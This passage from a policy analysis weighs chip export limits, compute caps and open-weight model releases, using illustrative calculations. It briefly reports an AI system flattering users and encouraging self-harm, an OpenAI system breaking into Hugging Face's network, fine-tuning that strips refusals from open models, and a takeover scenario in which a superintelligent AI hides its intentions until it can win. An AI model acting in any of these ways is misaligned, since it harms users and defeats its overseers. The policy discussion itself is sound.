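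None of these analyses estimates how many months strict limits would delay Chinese developers compared with licensed sales, though this is the most important quantity. The published figures are mostly chip counts or revenue. A calculation with made-up numbers shows how much the conclusion depends on the length of the delay.

Suppose each month of delay is worth 1 point if AI progress stays fast and 0.1 points if it plateaus. Suppose also that strict limits cost 4 points in lost sales, lost influence and faster Chinese chip-making. If d is the delay in months and p is the chance of fast progress, strict limits are better when:

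d × (p + 0.1 × (1 − p)) > 4

| Delay | Benefit if progress is fast | Benefit if it plateaus | Chance of fast progress needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 | 0.3 | Never enough |
| 6 months | 6 | 0.6 | 63% |
| 12 months | 12 | 1.2 | 26% |
| 24 months | 24 | 2.4 | 7% |

Someone who expected a six-month delay and gave fast progress a 50% chance in February would have favoured licensed sales by 0.7 points. If the year's events raised that chance to 80%, they would now favour strict limits by 0.9 points. Someone who expects a two-year delay would have favoured strict limits all along, and someone who expects a three-month delay would still oppose them.

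Someone fairly confident in World 1 should therefore want strict limits, and someone fairly confident in World 7 should want sales. The choice is close for those who are unsure about both progress and delay, which probably describes a careful government without a strong prior view. The companies have a clear financial interest in sales. ASML expects about 20% of its revenue this year to come from China, and Nvidia lobbied last year against an earlier bill to restrict sales. Officials should consider that interest when they weigh the companies' forecasts.

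A government can also use the calculation to decide what to study. Suppose it gives fast progress a 50% chance and thinks delays of 3 and 12 months are equally likely. Strict limits then lead by only about 0.1 points. Learning whether progress will be fast would be worth 1.6 points, and learning the length of the delay would be worth 1.2. Learning whether the downside of strict limits is 3 points or 5 would be worth only 0.4.

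The delay is easier to investigate than the future of AI progress, which no study can reveal. BIS could estimate how many chips smugglers move, how many working chips Chinese factories produce, and how much computing power Chinese developers rent abroad. The last two matter most, because a developer with enough domestic or rented chips would lose little time under either policy.

### Measures that suit most worlds

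Some measures, most clearly chip location checks, are worth having whichever side is right. A government with strict limits needs them to find smuggled chips, and one that licenses sales needs them to confirm that the approved buyer still has the chips. They would help a great deal in Worlds 1 and 5 and do little in Worlds 7 and 8, where the main risk is that foreign customers choose Chinese chips to avoid being tracked. Nvidia apparently considers that risk tolerable, since it announced on 30 November that companies outside the United States that rent out its chips must use its tracking software.

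*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) examined a version of the bill from March, which gave the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism and let it choose "periodic" audits instead of location tracking. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, points out that an operator who knows when inspectors are coming can move illicit chips first. Nuclear inspectors make short-notice visits for this reason.

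The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer of Nvidia, suggests that software wouldn't be enough either. Huang told senators that computers often stayed in their boxes for weeks or months before a data centre set them up. Nvidia tried to inspect Megaspeed's shipments, but Megaspeed blocked some of the checks and Nvidia stopped selling to it. Nvidia says it has found no proof of smuggling, and the Justice Department is investigating. A chip can't report its location while it is still in its box, so a good system needs surprise inspections as well as software.

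Regular reporting would also be useful in most scenarios. The public learned how many licences BIS had approved only because a committee chairman used special legal powers to release the records. If BIS published approvals and deliveries every few months, with trade secrets removed, analysts could see how much computing power each policy gives Chinese companies. This would cost little compared with either policy and would supply some of the evidence needed to choose between them.

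### Which steps are hard to undo

A government can't easily recover chips already sold, but the damage from a mistaken sale fades as newer chips make the old ones less valuable. Selling chip-making equipment by mistake does damage for longer because one machine can produce chips for years. But these machines need regular maintenance, and under the MATCH Act companies such as ASML would need US permission to service restricted tools in China. Refusing permission could partly reverse an earlier sale.

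Renting out chips is easier to reverse than selling them. If a Chinese company uses chips in a Malaysian data centre, the operator can cut off its access immediately, although nobody can take back a model the company has already trained. If ministers want to give Chinese companies some access while they wait for better evidence, monitored rental leaves them more options than shipping H200s to Beijing. BIS's November rule could support this approach, because it requires licences for large amounts of remote access rather than banning it.

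The ban on Blackwell sales would formally be temporary. If it took effect in January 2027, it could end as early as July 2028, by which time there should be better evidence about AI progress. But Chinese customers who redesign their systems around domestic chips may not come back when it ends. If many of them have already switched, as James suggests, a ban now would lose less business and cause less delay than one in 2025.

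### Caps on training compute

A cap on training compute would limit how much computing power a developer may use to train one model. Chatham House recommends compute thresholds as part of a layered system that would also control who can use advanced models through the cloud and how much they can use them. It argues that a hostile state would find it much harder to get around all the layers than just one. Large training runs need thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, so they are harder to hide than a new algorithm.

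The main argument against a fixed cap is that algorithms improve. If the computing power needed to train a given model halves every year, after three years a developer could stay within the cap and train a model that would originally have required eight times the cap. Regulators would have to keep lowering the cap, which is easier if an agency sets it, as Winter and Bullock recommend for such thresholds.

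Whether a cap is wise also depends on who accepts it. A cap on the United States alone could give China the lead in World 1, but might be acceptable in World 2. A joint cap would avoid that risk, but Sullivan and Feldman expect any mutual restraint agreement to be fragile, because the two governments distrust each other, would struggle to verify compliance and could gain a great deal by cheating. In the four bounded worlds, a cap would slow useful work and prevent less harm, since the main danger there is misuse, not loss of control.

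A cap on compute is easy to repeal, but if developers kept collecting chips while it was in force, repeal could cause the sudden jump in progress that Bostrom fears after a pause. Developing the means to verify a cap looks safer than imposing one. Verification would involve knowing where large groups of chips are and who is using them, which governments need to know for export controls anyway. Once they could verify a cap, the two countries could agree in advance on what evidence of danger would trigger a joint one.

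## Releasing model weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Once a developer publishes them, anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own machines, change it and pass it on. The developer cannot then cut off their access, whereas a data-centre operator can cut off a customer who rents chips.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases from 2025. In April, the company updated GPT-4o, which runs on servers it controls. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI went back to the old one. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were soon downloading over 3 million times a month.

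Publishing the weights also gives up most safeguards. The developer of a closed model can filter requests, watch for misuse and ban users. Someone with the weights can leave out the filters and use a little extra training, called fine-tuning, to stop the model from refusing harmful requests. People have fine-tuned thousands of open text models for that purpose.

Releasing weights also takes a remedy away from governments, because no order could disable copies already on thousands of private computers. In June 2026, by contrast, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two Claude models. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide, as Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*.

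### What a release offers and risks

Releasing model weights has benefits. When DeepSeek published its R1 model, independent safety researchers could examine the internals of a system close to the best available. A hospital can run an open model without sending patient records to an AI company, and no supplier can change or withdraw the model later. Competition from open models also lowers prices. Britain's AI Security Institute tests how well models carry out cyberattacks on simulated networks. In its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, one long run cost about $85 with either of two closed Claude models and an estimated $1.19 with the open DeepSeek V4-Pro, although it didn't get as far.

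Attackers pay the same low prices. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) studied Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. They used GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to turn such fixes into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

Defenders can also use open models. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them, used an earlier GLM model to help defend itself when an OpenAI system broke into its network in 2026. Hugging Face's chief executive thinks systems that stop one attack can stop millions more, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Papadatos calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can change its own.

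### Marginal risk

The marginal risk of a release is the harm it adds to what is already possible. Suppose criminals would carry out 100 successful ransomware attacks a year without a model and 104 with it. The model's marginal risk is 4 attacks a year, even if criminals use it in 50 of the 104, because the other 46 would have succeeded with another tool.

The OECD's *AI openness*, which summarises a report for policymakers, recommends comparing a release with keeping the model closed and with existing tools such as search engines. It also warns of a "boiling frog" effect. If a regulator permits any release that adds no more than 5 attacks, six developers can each add 4 and raise the total from 100 to 124 without breaking the rule, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next.

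The regulator could keep the baseline at 100, but then it would block the seventh developer for harm the first six caused, which blocking can't undo. It seems better to use the marginal figure to judge each release and the running total to decide how much to spend on defence. The regulator can also use the running total to tell when the limit of 5 is too generous.

### Where the burden of proof falls

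More than a hundred companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, signed Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* in July 2026. They argue that open weights let small firms and universities build on advanced models, keep the gains from AI widely shared, and free customers from depending on one supplier. They concede that a developer can't control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they answer that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect. Many signatories sell chips, cloud services or software that open models make more useful, so their agreement is weaker evidence than their number suggests.

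Anthropic did not sign, though it also opposes a blanket ban, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). It said it supports open models "that don't have dangerous capabilities", which does not settle what should happen with models that do.

AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary, proposes a rule for when the main estimates come out roughly equal. Governments should permit powerful open models by default and restrict one only on confident evidence of an unacceptable risk that less drastic measures can't reduce. Otherwise, according to the commentary, everyone will have to rent essential technology from a few companies, which it calls "digital feudalism". Safeguards inside the model are also only one line of defence, since banks can block suspicious payments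 and companies that make synthetic DNA can screen orders.

In *Beyond the Binary*, a report from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) put the burden of proof on developers. They would allow more openness as a developer demonstrates more safety. Most models could stay fully open, but one that exceeded a risk threshold would go only to vetted researchers, or to nobody. They think waiting for clear evidence of harm could be a serious mistake.

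When the evidence is thin, a rule that requires confident evidence of danger leads to release, and a rule that requires demonstrated safety leads to holding back. Either rule decides the matter before anyone weighs the evidence, which is the same objection Claxton made to significance tests. Low confidence in an estimate of harm doesn't make the harm small, and a developer can never prove that a model is safe against every future modification.

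Because a release can't be undone, there is some reason to prefer the stricter default, but only for abilities that no open model has yet. The more permissive default makes sense for a model that adds little to what is public. The commentary's August 2025 claim that the best models gave criminals only negligible advantages is no longer true in cybersecurity.

The two sides are closer on testing than on defaults. The commentary would accept requiring developers to get an outside evaluation before release, share it with government institutes, and explain in writing why they decided to publish. Özcan and colleagues want the same tests, but with common thresholds that could stop a release.

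### US policy since 2024

In July 2024, six months before President Biden left office, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, recommended that the government monitor open-weight models and prepare to act, but not restrict them yet.

Current policy is also permissive, though less clear. In August 2026 the White House showed companies a framework for voluntary testing of advanced models before release. It covers closed American models with the strongest hacking abilities and exempts open ones, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reported that people familiar with the plan said open models might face review later if their abilities jumped. Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's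 New De Facto AI* that the administration had still not published the framework in mid-October, so its exact coverage was unclear.

Chinese open models remain legal too. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes a mixture of procurement bans, technical defences and support for American competitors. In October, a new federal task force promised to assess AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In December, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, was urging lawmakers to preserve access to open models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

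Open models should get priority for testing rather than an exemption, because nobody can withdraw them after release, whereas a developer can withdraw a closed model that turns out to be dangerous. Testing closed models first makes some sense, since they preview what open models will do a few months later, but those tests don't show what people could do by modifying an open model.

### Alexander's case for neutrality

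The blogger Scott Alexander expects open-weight AI to be unsustainable in the long run, but in *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026) he advised people worried about AI risk not to campaign against it. His argument has five main premises.

1. Political systems resist preparing for disasters but react strongly, perhaps too strongly, once one has begun. He cites the September 11 attacks, COVID and the Hugging Face break-in.
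2. Early action is therefore expensive in political capital, and worth it only where the first visible harm would come too late.
3. A takeover by superintelligent AI is such a case, since a clever enough system would hide its intentions until it could win.
4. Criminal misuse of open models is not. Hackers would do billions of dollars of damage, and the government would step in long before the internet collapsed.
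5. The best closed models stay about six months ahead of open ones. If the closed models are safe, people can use them in that time to prepare for a dangerous open model.

He adds that supporters of open weights are numerous and determined, so a campaign for an early ban would use up its backers' goodwill and still fail. The supporters of open weights also have a point about freedom from corporate control, and he thinks they deserve a chance to show that open models can be safe.

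His second premise uses option value well. It concerns whether a later choice will still be available, which matters more than how bad the danger looks today. The other premises are partly testable.

### How far behind open models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared general benchmark scores. On 3 December the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and a public closed model had reached its score 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag, at least, is shorter than Alexander assumed.

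Even 93 days overstates the time available to prepare a defence, because it includes the 29 days after Moonshot published the weights, when anyone could already use them. The gap between a closed model reaching that level and an open one matching it was only 64 days. For other major open releases since 2024, the gap was between 71 and 175 days. Developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would give them a longer warning than the public had.

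The lag in cybersecurity is longer. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October estimate from the research group Epoch AI, Lee and Barry (2026) found that GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. AISI's July estimate, based on older open models, was four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Testers at CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open model for cyberattacks at its release but significantly weaker than the best closed American models.

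Estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones depend on the test. Epoch AI's general index put the average lag at four months in May (Edwards and Emberson, 2026, *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*). *How far behind are open models?* analyzed 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, so public scores may understate the lag.

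Six months is therefore a fair figure for the lag in hacking, but too long for general ability. Whether the lag gives a government enough time depends on how fast it can respond. If officials need six months to write a rule and start on the day a closed model acquires a dangerous skill, they finish just in time with a six-month lag and about four months late with a lag of 64 days. If they wait for the first attack with an open model, they are too late to prevent it, and the rule can only affect later releases.

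### Whether visible harm brings a response

The events of 2026 only partly support Alexander's first premise. Soon after the Hugging Face break-in, members of the House unveiled a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models, according to *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). But the break-in involved OpenAI's own system, and less than two weeks after the bill appeared, the White House exempted open models from its testing plan.

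A harder test came in October, when a rush of critical security flaws in widely used software became known as "Black October". A few weeks earlier, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, had argued that GLM-5.3 matched Claude Mythos, the closed model whose hacking skills had alarmed people in April, and that little had changed since its release. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert largely stood by this view but was nervous about it. He still thought existing trouble was accelerating, rather than that there had been a sudden break, but he no longer thought "fine" was quite the right word.

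If Lambert is right, his evidence supports only half of Alexander's argument. Gradual harm gives a society time to adapt, so waiting is less dangerous. But it may never produce the single shocking event that Alexander expects to set off a ban. Each month looks only slightly worse than the last, as companies patch more software and insurers raise their prices.

A ban might also fail, because the leading open models come from China and an American law can't stop Moonshot from publishing weights or a criminal in a third country from downloading them. It could keep the models out of American companies and off American websites, but that would mostly affect lawful users. Alexander's premise requires a response that works, which for foreign models probably means an agreement with China or better defences.

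### Biological attacks

Alexander is more worried about biological weapons, but thinks there will probably be a warning there too. Most bioterrorists have been incompetent, and the median number of deaths in the non-state incidents he looked at is zero. He argues that AI should make attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective. Someone might then kill two people instead of one, and the government would panic and ban everything.

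The strongest counterargument, he thinks, is that biological attacks are so rare, and AI improves so quickly, that there might be no attempts between those two points. The first AI-assisted attack could then be catastrophic.

If attempts happen at random at an average rate of r a year, the chance of none in t years is e^(−rt). The table uses this formula with invented rates to show the chance that no attempt comes in time to serve as a warning.

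| Attempts a year | 3 months between the two points | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One every two years | 88% | 78% | 61% |
| One | 78% | 61% | 37% |
| Four | 37% | 14% | 2% |

Alexander replies that AI will make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, which would put us in a lower row of the table. He may be right, but even with four attempts a year and a six-month interval, there is a 14% chance of no warning. And an attempt helps only if investigators learn that AI was involved and governments act before the next model comes out.

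How much this matters depends on the size of the worst outcome. Suppose there is a 10% chance that open models will become dangerous in this way. The first small attack does 10 points of harm, the catastrophe does 1,000, and an effective early ban loses 5 points of benefits. If q is the chance that the catastrophe comes without a warning, the expected harm from waiting is 0.1 × (10 × (1 − q) + 1,000 × q), which exceeds 5 when q is above about 4%. For hacking, where the worst outcome might do only 40 points of harm, the expected harm from waiting is never more than 4, so waiting is better whatever q is.

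Alexander's rule works well for hacking, but his own counterargument is strong enough to justify an exception for biology. His other reply, that hacking alone will alarm governments enough to make them act, looks weaker after October.

His advice still makes more sense for campaigners than for ministers. At a q of 14%, an effective ban would be worth about 10 points. But a campaign with only a 5% chance of winning one is worth half a point, and the campaigners may well have something better to do. Ministers who could impose the ban themselves don't have that reason to hold back. They could also choose a weaker measure, such as requiring developers to test models for biological skills before publishing them and to leave the most dangerous material out of the training data. Casper and colleagues report that such filtering has greatly reduced some models' knowledge of biological threats, though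 results vary with how developers do it.

### One developer, one government, many developers

A developer that waits to release a model's weights can still release them later. The public loses little from the delay if another developer soon releases a similar model, since people still get most of the benefit. But the delay may substantially hurt the developer's reputation and customer base, so its own view of the balance needs checking.

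For a government, it is less clear which option is easier to reverse. The government can lift a ban next year, but a ban, like a pause in AI development, can drive developers abroad or outlast its purpose. If it permits a release, it can still restrict the next model but not the one already released, which matters most just before an open model gains a new and dangerous skill.

Developers who decide separately face the unilateralist's curse, because the most optimistic one can publish the weights regardless of what the others think. Özcan and colleagues describe a similar case in 2025. Anthropic flagged its closed model Claude Opus 4 as carrying a potentially high risk of helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek, meanwhile, published the weights of an updated R1 that scored higher on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure weapons knowledge,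 so R1 may have been less dangerous than Opus 4, but no common standard existed to settle the question.

The desire for market share pushes all companies towards release, so their misjudgements aren't purely random. Sharing test results would correct honest mistakes but wouldn't remove this pressure, so developers would need to agree on a threshold in advance and have someone outside the companies check whether it is met.

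### Staged and delayed release

A developer can also release a model in stages. Casper and colleagues use "staged deployment" to mean giving partial access before publishing the weights, so that the developer can watch for unexpected uses and change its safeguards or plans. The developer might first offer access through its own servers, then let vetted researchers modify the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment where they never receive the weights.

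Moonshot briefly staged its release of Kimi K3.1 Pro. It offered the model through its own service on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Twelve days is enough to find obvious faults. But a stage has option value only if a bad result would stop the next one, and a company will find it hard to stop once it has announced a date. It would do better to announce which findings would delay the weights.

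During the early stages, testers also have to try fine-tuning the model themselves before the release. Watching customers use the model through a filter shows little about what they could do after removing the filter.

Özcan and colleagues suggest letting credentialed researchers download the riskier models, as biomedical databases do with sensitive records. The main weakness of this approach is that someone could leak the weights. If 500 people each have a 0.1% chance of leaking them, there is a 39% chance that at least one will, and one leak is enough to make the weights public. For the most dangerous models, giving researchers access through a sandbox is safer than allowing downloads.

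Delaying the release of weights can help even if the developer learns nothing in the meantime, because defenders can use the closed version to find and fix weaknesses first. AISI regards the lag between closed and open models as preparation time. The delay is wasted if nobody uses it. The Firefox attacks suggest that one good use would be getting finished security fixes to users faster, which would help under any policy on open weights.

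### When a comparable model is already public

Withholding a model's weights prevents much less harm once people can download a similar model. When Amazon published Ergo on 1 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro had been public for almost a month. Ergo scored 323 on the index Raschka used, and Kimi scored 337. Going by general ability alone, withholding Ergo would have denied criminals very little, and it would have sent lawful users who wanted open weights to a Chinese model.

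However, a model with an average overall score could still answer questions about pathogens better than any public model. The developer should therefore fine-tune its model and the public ones, then compare them skill by skill.

Even if open models already match every skill of the new model, a developer that withholds the weights can still monitor its customers, fix faults and cut off abusers, some of whom would not bother to set up another model. It can publish later if new tests are reassuring. It also avoids committing itself to publishing its next model, which may be the first with a skill that no open model has.
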